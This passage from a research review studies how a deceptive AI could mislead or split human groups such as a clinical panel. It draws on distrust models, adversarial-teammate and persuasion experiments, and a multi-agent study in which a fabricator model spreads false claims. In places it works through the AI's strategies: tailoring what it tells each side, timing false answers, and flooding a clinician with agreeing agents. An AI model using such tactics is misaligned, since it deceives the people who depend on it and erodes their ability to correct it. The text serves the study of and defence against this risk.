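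O'Connor and Weatherall suggest addressing a real split through a neutral party, such as an independent panel convened by a national science funder to review the Lyme evidence. Entrenched researchers might listen to people whose beliefs are closer to their own than their opponents' are. In the example, someone at .7 who was testing B could influence both the clinician at .40 and her colleagues. But if anti-updating had driven the two sides close to 0 and 1, someone exactly in the middle would have almost no influence on either at m = 2. An AI that presented itself differently to each side would still have full access to both, and the panel might well choose it as the mediator.

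### Distrust that spreads to other questions

People who disagree about one factual question often disagree about others that have no obvious connection with it. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extend the model to explain this without assuming a shared ideology. Their agents investigate two unrelated questions at once, and each decides how far to trust another by comparing beliefs on both:

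$$d=\sqrt{(\text{gap on question 1})^2+(\text{gap on question 2})^2}$$

The largest possible distance is now √2, or about 1.41, instead of 1, so lasting splits become possible once m passes 1/√2, or about .71. With three questions the largest distance is 1.73, and by the same reasoning the threshold is about .58. A group that discusses several questions can therefore split at a level of distrust too low to split a group that discusses only one.

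In the simplest version, half the agents start certain of the truth on the first question and half start certain of the falsehood. Their views on the second question start at random. When the group also splits on the second question, the new split tends to follow the old one more closely than it would by chance. Which camp ends up with which belief varies from run to run, because the two questions are unrelated. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that, because nobody changes their mind about the first question in this version, an agent's belief about it could equally stand for a fixed identity, such as a political party.

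The same thing happens when all beliefs start at random and when there are three questions instead of two. The match between beliefs is closest at moderate levels of distrust. At high levels, a group with two questions can split into four camps, one for each combination of answers.

One bad report could therefore damage a group's judgement on a question that the report never mentioned. To see how, suppose that the panel is also deciding whether a new scan is better than the old one. The tenth clinician is at .45 on the scan and her colleagues are at .60, so they are using it and she isn't. With m still at 2:

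- Before the AI's report, the gaps are .40 on the treatment and .15 on the scan. The combined distance is .43 and d·m is .85. She discounts her colleagues' results on the scan heavily, but she still learns from them and could soon pass .5.
- After the report, the gap on the treatment is .55. The combined distance is .57 and d·m is 1.14. She now ignores her colleagues on the scan as well.

If she compared views on the scan alone, d·m would be only .3. The AI told her nothing about scans, and she and her colleagues nearly agree about them, but she has lost her only source of evidence on the new scan.

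This depends on how people combine their disagreements across questions. Weatherall and O'Connor note that people might instead judge one another by the question they agree on most. Comparing more questions could then increase trust but never reduce it, and a panel with a long history of agreement on other matters would be harder to divide. People probably do some of both.

There is experimental evidence that distrust carries over from one topic to another. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), people sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" while seeing the answers of four supposed participants that were actually algorithms. Two of the four usually shared the person's political views and two usually didn't. In each pair, one was right about the shapes 80% of the time and the other half the time, no better than guessing. After seeing how often each one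 agreed with them politically and got the shapes right, people chose whose advice to take on new shapes, believing that a bonus depended on their performance.

Participants chose the guesser who shared their politics on 30% of trials and the accurate source who didn't on 24%. They also rated the guesser's competence at the task higher, at 69 out of 100 against 63. The first experiment counted only the 97 people who had correctly learned which sources shared their politics, but a second sample showed the same pattern. Political disagreement reduced trust but didn't eliminate it, since people still preferred an accurate opponent to an inaccurate one.

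### Trust as something a group can use up

Both of these models keep m fixed. Malhotra (2026), in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, lets trust itself rise and fall. The paper treats trust as a shared resource like a fishery, which everyone depends on and which too much use of the wrong kind can exhaust. If T is the level of trust, from 0 to 1, it changes according to

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\alpha\,G\,(1-T)-\beta\,M\,T$$

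G is the average attention people give to credible content, and M is the average attention they give to misinformation. The constant α sets how strongly G repairs trust, and β sets how strongly M harms it. Trust also affects attention, because credible content takes less effort to process when trust is high.

A simplified case shows what this feedback does. If everybody experiences the same level of trust, Malhotra's attention formulas make G roughly (1 − η)T and M roughly η(1 − T), where η is people's average leaning towards misinformation. The equation then becomes

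$$\frac{dT}{dt}=T(1-T)\,\bigl[\alpha(1-\eta)-\beta\eta\bigr]$$

The sign of the bracket determines whether trust rises or falls. Trust rises towards 1 if η is below α/(α + β) and falls towards 0 if η is above it. When harm is 1.5 times as strong as repair, the tipping point is η = .40. A group just below that point would look healthy, but a modest change in what its members read could make trust fall.

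In the full model, friends also influence each other and people drop contacts unlike themselves. The model produces four patterns: high trust, collapse, polarization and a mixed state in between. Trust survives or fails depending mainly on the balance of repair and harm, while division depends mainly on how strongly people seek out others like themselves and how often they change contacts. Divided groups appeared at many levels of trust, so a campaign that restored trust in general might leave a split in place.

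Malhotra also simulated a temporary surge of misinformation. Trust fell and attention moved towards misinformation, a result Malhotra describes as a kind of lock-in. But in the simplified equation, trust recovers after a surge unless people's preferences have changed too, so the lock-in may depend on other details of the model.

This may not carry over to a deceptive AI. The model doesn't include a source that chooses its reports strategically, and Malhotra didn't fit it to data. It also assumes that exposure to misinformation damages trust in everything else. That seems plausible if the clinicians discover that their AI has been lying and start to doubt one another's reports too. If they never find out, their trust might not change, and the AI would have no reason to damage it.

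### Whether people really ignore those who disagree

People trust others more when they share their opinions. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, described an abortion researcher to 1,776 people, varying the researcher's qualifications and opinions. Agreeing with the participant had more than twice the effect of being qualified. Participants gave an average trust rating of 5.05 to a mechanical engineer with little research experience who agreed with them, and 4.01 to a medically trained researcher with long experience who disagreed.

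That is strong evidence of belief-based distrust, but the topic was chosen because people moralise it. Disagreement over two treatments for the same disease might provoke much less distrust, although the Lyme dispute suggests that medical questions can provoke it too. The rating of 4.01 is also far from complete distrust, and in the model a split lasts only if influence falls to zero.

Distrust of AI systems seems to be weaker. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets. The chatbots changed people's trust in the headlines whether or not the outlets matched the person's politics. Political distance made only a small difference, and only for some true headlines.

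Wrong answers also changed how much people trusted headlines. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct answer raised it. Calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, raising trust by 0.45 points in one study and 0.27 in the other.

When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. So although people didn't ignore a chatbot that leaned the other way, many would never have used it given the choice.

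In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tried to create distrust directly. ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans about a belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that the system was biased against their party, shown beside a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Agreement with the belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw the warning, compared with 1.20 points among those who did not.

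Of the people who saw no warning, 34% gave up the belief completely, as did 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. Under the belief-distance rule with m well above 1, neither group should have moved much, because the AI openly argued against their belief. Either m is low for AI sources, or people judge an AI on something other than whether it agrees with them. The comparison is loose, because these were single conversations built on arguments, whereas the model is about reported results.

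If the difference is real, the worked example is more worrying, because the clinicians might dismiss colleagues in the other camp but keep listening to an AI that disagreed with them. The AI wouldn't have to agree with either camp for both to keep listening to it.

### Whether people move away from their opponents

Anti-updating has less support. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a study in which some conservatives became more sceptical about climate change after learning that scientists agree on it. But Takács, Flache and Mäs looked for this kind of shift in two experiments and didn't find it (*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, 2016).

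In the first study, 89 Dutch students gave opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion and answered again. On average, the further away the other opinion was, the further the students moved towards it. The main exception was students who already agreed with the other person. They tended to move slightly away, perhaps to be a little different.

In the second experiment, researchers tried to make 100 students dislike their partners, for example by telling them the partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them an insulting message. After the students saw their partner's opinion, 8.7% of responses moved away from it, compared with 7.4% when the researchers hadn't encouraged dislike. That difference could easily be due to chance.

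These results also count against the milder version of the model, which predicts that distant opinions have little effect. But the situation differed from a feud between two groups of doctors, because the partners were anonymous, the questions had no correct answers, and the attempt to create dislike lowered average liking by only about four points out of 100.

Research on correcting misinformation supports the same conclusion. *Processing political misinformation* found no sign in two experiments that corrections strengthened political supporters' false beliefs, and it notes that a well-known 2005 finding of this effect did not replicate in 2006. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* also found that corrections generally don't backfire. The one partial exception was in the open-ended answers of people who had reason to be sceptical of the correction.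 The version in which members simply stop listening is therefore safer to apply to a real panel, and it is enough to produce the split in the example.

### Whether the rule is reasonable

O'Connor and Weatherall think discounting evidence in this way is justifiable, though they don't claim it is fully rational. Scientists can't check every result, so they have to judge which colleagues are reliable, and a colleague's other conclusions are some guide to that. If a paediatrician told you that cow's milk has no nutrition, you would be right to be wary of whatever data she showed you next. They also point out that one could derive their formulas from Bayes' rule by assuming the listener has suitable beliefs about when colleagues report results that didn't happen.

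This defence works better for some members than for others. A clinician who is certain that milk is nutritious has good grounds for doubting someone who denies it. The clinician at .55 hardly has an opinion, so it is odd for her to treat a colleague at .95 as unreliable. She does so because the formula depends only on the distance between their beliefs, not on how much she knows. A more sensible rule would let undecided people learn from confident ones, which would protect the person the AI targets in the example.

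Belief-based distrust can also fail to protect a group from deception, which is its justification. O'Connor and Weatherall accept that a group facing a real propagandist needs some way to discount what it hears, but they suggest that other tests, such as checking a source's track record, are less likely to split the group. In the example, the clinician distrusts nine honest colleagues but not the one deceptive source.

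A lasting disagreement doesn't prove that somebody has reasoned badly. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) finds that when people hold beliefs about several things at once, some kinds of divergence can persist in the long run even if everyone is perfectly rational and follows Bayes' rule.

### Whether one holdout is a split

The 50% figure includes runs in which a single agent held out against everyone else. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge that some readers won't call this polarization, but any minimum size for the smaller camp would be arbitrary. Counting single holdouts does affect how to read the results. For example, splits were slightly more common in larger groups simply because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one holdout.

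In their later paper, they add that a small minority can matter a great deal. Most people accept that vaccines are safe, but the few who don't can still create a serious public health risk. On the panel, the effect of a minority depends on how the clinicians decide. If they vote by majority, the AI has done little more than take away one vote out of ten. If they need unanimity, the single clinician at .40 can block the better treatment for as long as she stays on the panel.

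For the group as a whole, a split may still be better than agreeing on the wrong answer. *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) simulates 400 agents in two communities who learn whose advice to believe, and measures how much payoff they lose by not always choosing the better option. In the settings chosen to illustrate each outcome, the loss was 450 when both communities found the better option, 5,998 when they stayed divided and 11,988 when both settled on the worse one. A divided group loses about half as much as one that agrees on the worse option because half of its members are right, and they keep producing evidence that the others could use if they started listening again.

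## What deceptive or contrary AI teammates do to human groups

Few researchers have tested a deceptive AI in a real human team. The experiment most similar to the clinicians' panel used a trivia game.

### A teammate that turns against the team

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, had 75 university students play in teams of three, with an AI assistant as a fourth member. A game lasted 25 rounds, and each round had four steps:

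1. The students chose how difficult a question they wanted.
2. Each student answered it alone and said how confident she was.
3. The students discussed their answers and the AI's answer. Each then divided her points among the four members according to whom she trusted.
4. They learned the right answer, and the team scored the points that had gone to members who were right.

The score therefore measures how well a team knows whom to believe. The points work like the weights in DeGroot's averaging model, except that the students could change them every round.

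For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. For the other fifteen, it worked against the team, using a program that predicted how the students' trust would change and chose when to answer wrongly. One of the program's two versions predicted trust better than the other.

The 13 teams that faced the stronger attacker scored significantly lower than they had before the attack (p < .01). The 12 teams that faced the weaker one also scored lower on average, but chance could explain the drop (p = .12). An experiment with 12 teams can easily miss a moderate effect, so the weaker attacker may still have done harm.

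As the stronger attacker's errors mounted, the students gave fewer and fewer points to the answer it supported, but Musaffar and colleagues say this distrust came only after significant harm. The students never learned to rely on their group's best member or to discount its worst. The members may have been too similar in ability to tell apart, or people may be slow to judge one another. A group that stops trusting its AI gains less if it doesn't know which member to trust instead.

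Teams would have lost some points even without clever timing by the AI. If each student gave the AI a quarter of their points, and the AI went from 75% right to always wrong, the team would lose about 19% of the available points even if the students' judgement stayed the same. No team kept an honest AI for all 25 rounds or played without an AI. The experiment therefore shows that teams did worse than they had with a helpful assistant, but not whether they did worse than they would have with no assistant.

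The students also learned after every question who had been right. Clinicians may wait months to see how a patient does, so they would probably take longer to become suspicious. But slow feedback would also hamper this attacker, which relied on data about who had been right to predict trust. Musaffar and colleagues think their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world for reasons like this. A simpler attack that gave the same false answer every time wouldn't need the feedback.

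The researchers also tested AI as a referee, giving several language models each team's record and chat logs and asking them to divide the points. Most did slightly worse than the students, one did slightly better, and the attack lowered all their scores. The researchers tested only one model both with and without the chat logs. It did noticeably better with them, so the way people discuss an answer seems to contain useful clues that are missing from a record of wins and losses.

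### A contrary teammate that people don't recognise

The students knew which member was the AI, but Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) hid this from participants in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. They put 905 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat about one of three tasks: ranking equipment for surviving a crash in the snow, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. In some groups, one or two of the three members were language models with names like Kevin and Bob. The researchers instructed some models to be supportive and others to be contrarian.

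People could barely tell their AI teammates from their human ones. They judged 31% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human teammates to be AI.

A contrarian AI still lowered psychological safety, meaning how safe people felt raising problems or taking risks, by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. Raters who didn't know which groups contained an AI scored discussion quality 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and had no clear effect on psychological safety. These results changed little when the researchers adjusted for how good each person was at spotting the AI.

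On the survival task, though, which was the only one with an expert answer, people who had talked with one contrarian AI improved their own rankings by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups did. A member who constantly disagrees can make people think harder, even if they find that member unpleasant.

The contrarian models had instructions to stay constructive and didn't try to spread a falsehood. The main thing they hid was that they were machines. The finding about safety is the worrying one for the panel, because in the standard model a group corrects its mistakes when everyone shares every result. A clinician who expects an argument whenever she speaks might keep her cases to herself, and the panel would then lose evidence even though nobody had lied about it. Yan and colleagues didn't test this, since nobody in their groups held private evidence. Their participants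 were also strangers who talked for only ten minutes.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that comes closer to the stubborn agents of the averaging models. People and AI agents met in random pairs for 40 rounds and tried to agree on a description of an abstract shape. The final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group when one member in eight was an AI, but 23% less alike when one in three was. When three in four were AIs, agreement was strong again, but the humans had mostly adopted the AIs' way of describing the shape.

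Chen and colleagues then told the agents in the one-in-three group to stick to their own descriptions. Agreement fell by another 10%, but the agents gained more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, stubborn members who agree with one another eventually bring everyone to their position.

But a description of a shape can't be false, so this is evidence about agreement, not error. There were also few groups. The one-in-eight condition had only three agents, which implies 24 participants, so one unusual group could have produced that result.

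### Several AI agents against one person

An operator can add the same AI system to a group under several names. People may then mistake agreement among these members for independent support.

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people each discuss one question about facts and one about values with three AI agents. People gave their opinion at the start and after each of four rounds of chat. In one condition, all three agents disagreed with the person throughout. In another, one agent disagreed and the other two agreed with the person. In the third, one agent disagreed at first, and the other two switched to its view in the last two rounds.

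On factual questions, the united majority changed opinions fastest and most. The lone dissenter had the smallest and slowest effect, although it sometimes seemed to produce a deeper change of mind. A companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), reports that confidence rose late in the condition where agents switched sides one after another, and ended well above the level in the lone-dissenter condition. People may have treated each switch as new evidence.

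A single deceptive AI on a panel of ten starts as the lone dissenter, which was the weakest position in this experiment. But if it wins over a clinician or two, the others will see its view gaining support from colleagues they trust.

Unanimity can also look suspicious. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, inferred that they were applying coordinated pressure and became surer of their original view. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025) describes a similar result from a smaller study at the National University of Singapore, in which 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents that they knew were AI. When the agents disagreed with them, three were more persuasive than one, but five were less persuasive than three, and some people moved further from the agents' view.

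The share of participants who felt pressure to fit in rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. Each condition had only about 31 people, so these percentages represent roughly one, four and six people, and the exact figures don't mean much. When the agents agreed with a participant, adding more of them made her views more extreme. An operator who wanted to split a panel might therefore do better to give each clinician several agents that agree with her than five that argue against her.

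Adding AI advisers doesn't necessarily help, even when they are honest. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested 348 people, participants were more accurate with a small panel of AI advisers than with a single one, but larger panels didn't improve accuracy further.

### How far one conversation moves a person

There is much more evidence on one AI talking to one person. In the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, a conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the AI's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and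 instructions would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when people could talk with it than when they read a 200-word message it had written. But tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average. An AI's ability to write a different message for each clinician may therefore matter more for hiding from each one what it tells the others than for persuading them.

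Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 12.9. None of the 275 people who argued against the AI in the paper's first two studies did better than its average.

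The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When limited to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Taking turns in a ten-person meeting might limit an AI in the same way, unless the AI writes the summaries, as in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment.

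These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

### Whether false claims persuade better

In the 2025 experiments, changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was more persuasive than any other instruction, but it also led to more errors. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under others. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

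The evidence suggests that a model's persuasiveness depended on how many claims it made, not on whether they were false. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it persuaded people no better. However, a model that makes more claims also gets more of them wrong.

The 2026 experiments had similar results. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well across human and AI speakers, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Listeners also couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

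This differs from the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, where an instruction to be truthful removed most of the AI's effect, probably because few true facts support a false conspiracy theory. On an ordinary policy question or a close medical one, listeners might respond to a lying source just as they would to an honest one, at least until somebody checked the claims.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

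In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a persuasive AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test whether it could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and some of these people had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

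Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the vote had been on a monthly payment of $1,500, the quiet persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four people in ten never saw a mention. But those who probably had more exposure weren't more persuaded. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet the effect was no larger. In the Bayesian models, weak reports do add up. Brief remarks about a policy may not add up the way trial results do, or two or three remarks in eight weeks may be too few for a cumulative effect to show.

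Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version, and they were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

These results are only partly reassuring for the panel, because the clinicians ask their AI about treatment B directly, rather than the topic having to come up in conversation. A smaller test in the same study is closer to their situation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account or quietly favoured social media. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about half the effect of an openly persuasive conversation, and five times the effect of the stray remarks.

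### From one listener to a panel

A shift of, say, 13 points can leave a panel almost unchanged or divide it, depending on whom the AI reaches and how the members learn from one another. The figure therefore can't be applied directly to a whole group. As an example, suppose that the AI talks once with one or more of the ten clinicians and, as a simplification, that points of agreement are credences.

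In a hypothetical panel, ten clinicians each start at .80 and average their opinions with equal weight. If the AI moves one clinician to .67, the panel settles at .787. If it moves all ten that far, the panel settles at .67. Discussion dilutes the effect in the first case but can't in the second, because everyone has moved the same way.

In the panel from the distrust example, which compares results, nine clinicians are at .95 and one is at .55. A 13-point shift lowers her to .42. If she trusts her colleagues, their next round of results, if average, raises her to about .82. With a distrust multiplier of 2, she becomes a permanent holdout, as she did after the spurious report.

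The persuasion experiments show that persuasion wears off, which these models leave out. If the 13-point shift shrank to 2 points, as it did in the long follow-up, she would drift back to .53. She would start using B again, and her view would be close enough to her colleagues' for even those who had become certain of B to influence her. The split would close within months unless the AI kept renewing it. But if a panel voted the same afternoon, the effect would still be almost at full strength.

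An average effect on opinions also doesn't show what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. A clinician's vote or prescription might therefore change more or less than her stated opinion.

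It is also unclear how readily people share beliefs they got from an AI. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post after talking with an AI that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. The two AIs changed private belief by similar amounts, but the one arguing against the theory clearly changed what people wrote, while the one arguing for it had little effect. If that holds in other settings, false beliefs might spread less readily from person to person than the averaging models assume. This difference might matter less on a panel, because every member has to give a view.

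Colleagues could also correct the false beliefs. When Costello et al. told people that the AI had misled them and had the AI rebut its own false claims, belief in the conspiracy fell by 15 to 19 points and ended lower than it had started. This is strong evidence that such beliefs are reversible. But a colleague usually can't tell the others that the source lied, because she doesn't know it did and may have heard the same story from it herself.

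In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs held discussions by video call with a talking AI that subtly tried to persuade them. When the AI was in the call with both people, they examined its claims more critically, but politeness kept them responding to it, which gave it more chances to influence them. When each person had to consult it in a private room, they chose what to bring back to the discussion and used the AI to support what they already thought. Its persuasion then went unnoticed because it looked like confirmation. With only 18 pairs, the study is more a description than a measurement, but it suggests that private use could be more dangerous for a panel.

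### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have measured whether one AI can cause a lasting split in a human group on a question without quick feedback. This is the main risk in the distrust models, but each existing study lacks some of these conditions. The trivia teams had a deceptive AI, but they learned the right answer every round and their game ended after 25 questions. Yan and colleagues' groups talked for only ten minutes. Chen and colleagues' groups lasted 40 rounds, but their task did not involve a factual question.

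Two other studies are closely related. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) placed people and AI agents together in a network and tracked their opinions. The mixed network ended up less polarised than the others in the study, but the results are preliminary, and the agents weren't trying to divide anyone. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) placed recruited people among simulated users to study polarisation, so it can't show what happens when human members persuade or distrust one another.

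In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign each group an honest or a deceptive AI and pose a question whose answer stays hidden for weeks. They would then remove the AI and check whether the members still disagreed and whether they had stopped listening to each other. The test would need many groups, because each group counts as only one observation and groups with an honest AI sometimes split too.

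A study of lasting splits would also be ethically difficult, because it would have to leave the false belief in place for weeks. Costello and colleagues misled people but corrected them before the session ended. An invented question, such as which of two made-up treatments works better, would reduce the harm, but people might not care enough about it to distrust anyone who disagreed.

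## What happens in populations of language models

Researchers can mislead language models for as long as they like without hurting anybody. They can also run hundreds of groups, remove the deceiver halfway through and read every message. The results matter for human groups too, because whatever misleads AI assistants may also reach the people who use them.

### One fabricator among five honest agents

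Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, ran something close to the missing experiment. They put one fabricator, a language model with instructions to promote a false claim, in a group with five honest agents that had no instructions to favour either side. A trial runs like this:

1. Before the others act, the fabricator sends out messages and publishes an article supporting the claim.
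2. In each round, every agent searches a small simulated web for the claim and reads the top three results, along with its neighbours' latest messages and its own notes.
3. It accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain, and sends its neighbours a message explaining why.
4. It updates its notes. If it accepted the claim, it also publishes an article, which the others can find in the next round.

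After ten rounds, the researchers counted how many honest agents accepted the claim. They used 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as an invented seventh member of the Korean pop group IVE. The table shows results for seven of the ten models, averaged over three network structures.

| Model | Accepts when asked alone | Honest agents who accept after ten rounds | Claims that all five accept |
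|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 31.8% |

Across all ten models, acceptance was 0% to 9% when a model answered alone and 34% to 96% after ten rounds in a group. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since Qwen3-32B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

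The values in the last two columns are close, so groups seldom stayed divided, and when they failed, they usually reached a false consensus. When a group of Qwen3-8B agents didn't unanimously accept a claim, only about one agent in five accepted it on average.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. An agent that reads three articles about a pop group's new member and finds nothing that contradicts them has little reason to doubt them. But the four Qwen models also accepted 82% of the impossible claims, such as the discovery of the largest prime number, compared with 98% of the most plausible ones.

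### Reading mattered more than talking

Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B agents with only some of their usual sources of information. The agents accepted 85.0% of the claims with only web search, about as many as with all their sources, and 27.5% with only conversation. In a separate test with no interaction, acceptance was 88.1% when just one of ten search results was a fabricated page.

The researchers compared a complete network, a tree with the fabricator at the top, and two loosely joined communities. These limited who could message whom, but everyone searched the same web, so an article could reach all of them at once. This weakens the experiment as a test of network structure. For most models, the structure changed final acceptance by only a few points. The exception was Claude Opus 5, whose final acceptance was 47% in the complete network and 34% in the two communities.

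Network structure had a clearer effect on speed. Among claims that some agents accepted after the first round, the last Qwen agent to accept did so in round 3.7 on average with two communities, and in round 5.1 with a complete network. In Zollman's model, by contrast, complete networks are faster. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours get more conflicting messages, which delays them.

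The number of fabricators made little difference, as would be expected if one article is enough to persuade. With five honest agents, going from one fabricator to five raised acceptance from 84.4% to 88.5%. With nine honest agents, one fabricator still achieved 83.4%.

The fabricator's ability may matter more, at least against stronger models. In the main experiment, the fabricator ran on the same model as the honest agents. When Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the fabricator instead, acceptance in a complete network fell from 47% to 10% for Claude Opus 5 and from 52% to 31% for GPT-5.5. The two Llama models, however, became more vulnerable, and the comparison is rough because the second test used only 100 of the claims. Stronger models sometimes refused to play the fabricator in the main experiment, but Qwen3-8B never refused, which suggests that refusals weren't the only reason for their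 lower acceptance.

### After the fabricator leaves

In tests with two small models, the researchers stopped the fabricator just before its turn in round 5. Five rounds later, acceptance of the fabricator's claims was within 0.8 percentage points of its round-5 level, whether the claims were plausible or impossible. Groups whose fabricator stayed active ended at most 2.6 points higher.

The fabricator's articles remained after it left. Acceptance in the main experiment was also high when honest agents couldn't publish, so the fabricator's own articles were probably enough to keep agents accepting the claim. A panel that stopped using a deceptive AI but kept its reports in a shared folder would be in a similar position.

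Yu and colleagues tested four defences on Qwen3-8B in a complete network. The first two in the table applied from the start, and the last two began in round 6, after the fabricator had gone.

| Defence | Honest agents who accept | Claims that all five accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official" label on every genuine web page | 83.4% | 80.0% |
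| Refutation articles added to the web | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels probably failed because the genuine pages didn't mention the invented things, so making those pages more credible didn't contradict the claim. Agents could see refutations only if they ranked high enough to appear in the search results, whereas the correction was sent to every agent directly.

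The correction also left more groups divided. At least 21% of groups ended divided after it, compared with at most 15% without a defence. These limits follow from the two columns, because a divided group of five has between one and four believers. Division is still much better than a false consensus, but a group that needs unanimity could remain stuck.

### Two papers that disagree about structure

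In October 2026, two papers reached nearly opposite conclusions about how network structure affects populations of language models. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that structure explains almost none of the outcome. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found that structure matters, and that which models occupy the hubs matters a great deal.

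Dhayalkar began by measuring how one model responds to another's opinion. He showed the model a chat history in which it had apparently given a claim some credence, such as .35, then showed it a peer's credence and asked for a new one. He calculated the new credence as an average based on the probabilities the model assigned to each possible digit, rather than using the single number it wrote. He ran 73,080 of these tests on eight small open models, using claims that were true, uncertain or popular myths, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory.

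If the models averaged opinions as DeGroot's members do, each new credence would lie between the old one and the peer's. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new credences fell outside that range. When the two opinions were at least .30 apart, 5% to 24% of responses moved away from the peer's opinion.

This counts less against the Friedkin-Johnsen model than against DeGroot's. The experimenter had written the "old" credence into the chat, and the language models tended to drift away from it even when no peer was present. Some drifted towards the truth, while the two smallest drifted upwards on true and false claims alike. Such drift can easily carry an agent outside the range of the two opinions, just as a member of Friedkin and Johnsen's group can end up there when her initial view lies outside the range. When Dhayalkar counted only the responses that left the range in the direction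 opposite to the drift, the share was below 13% for seven of the eight models.

Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 networks. The network's connectivity explained none of the differences in final average credence. Similarly, in groups of 12 real agents, changing the network structure moved final credence in false claims by at most .11, while changing the model moved it by up to .82. For four of the eight models, populations ended up believing the false claims even without a deceiver.

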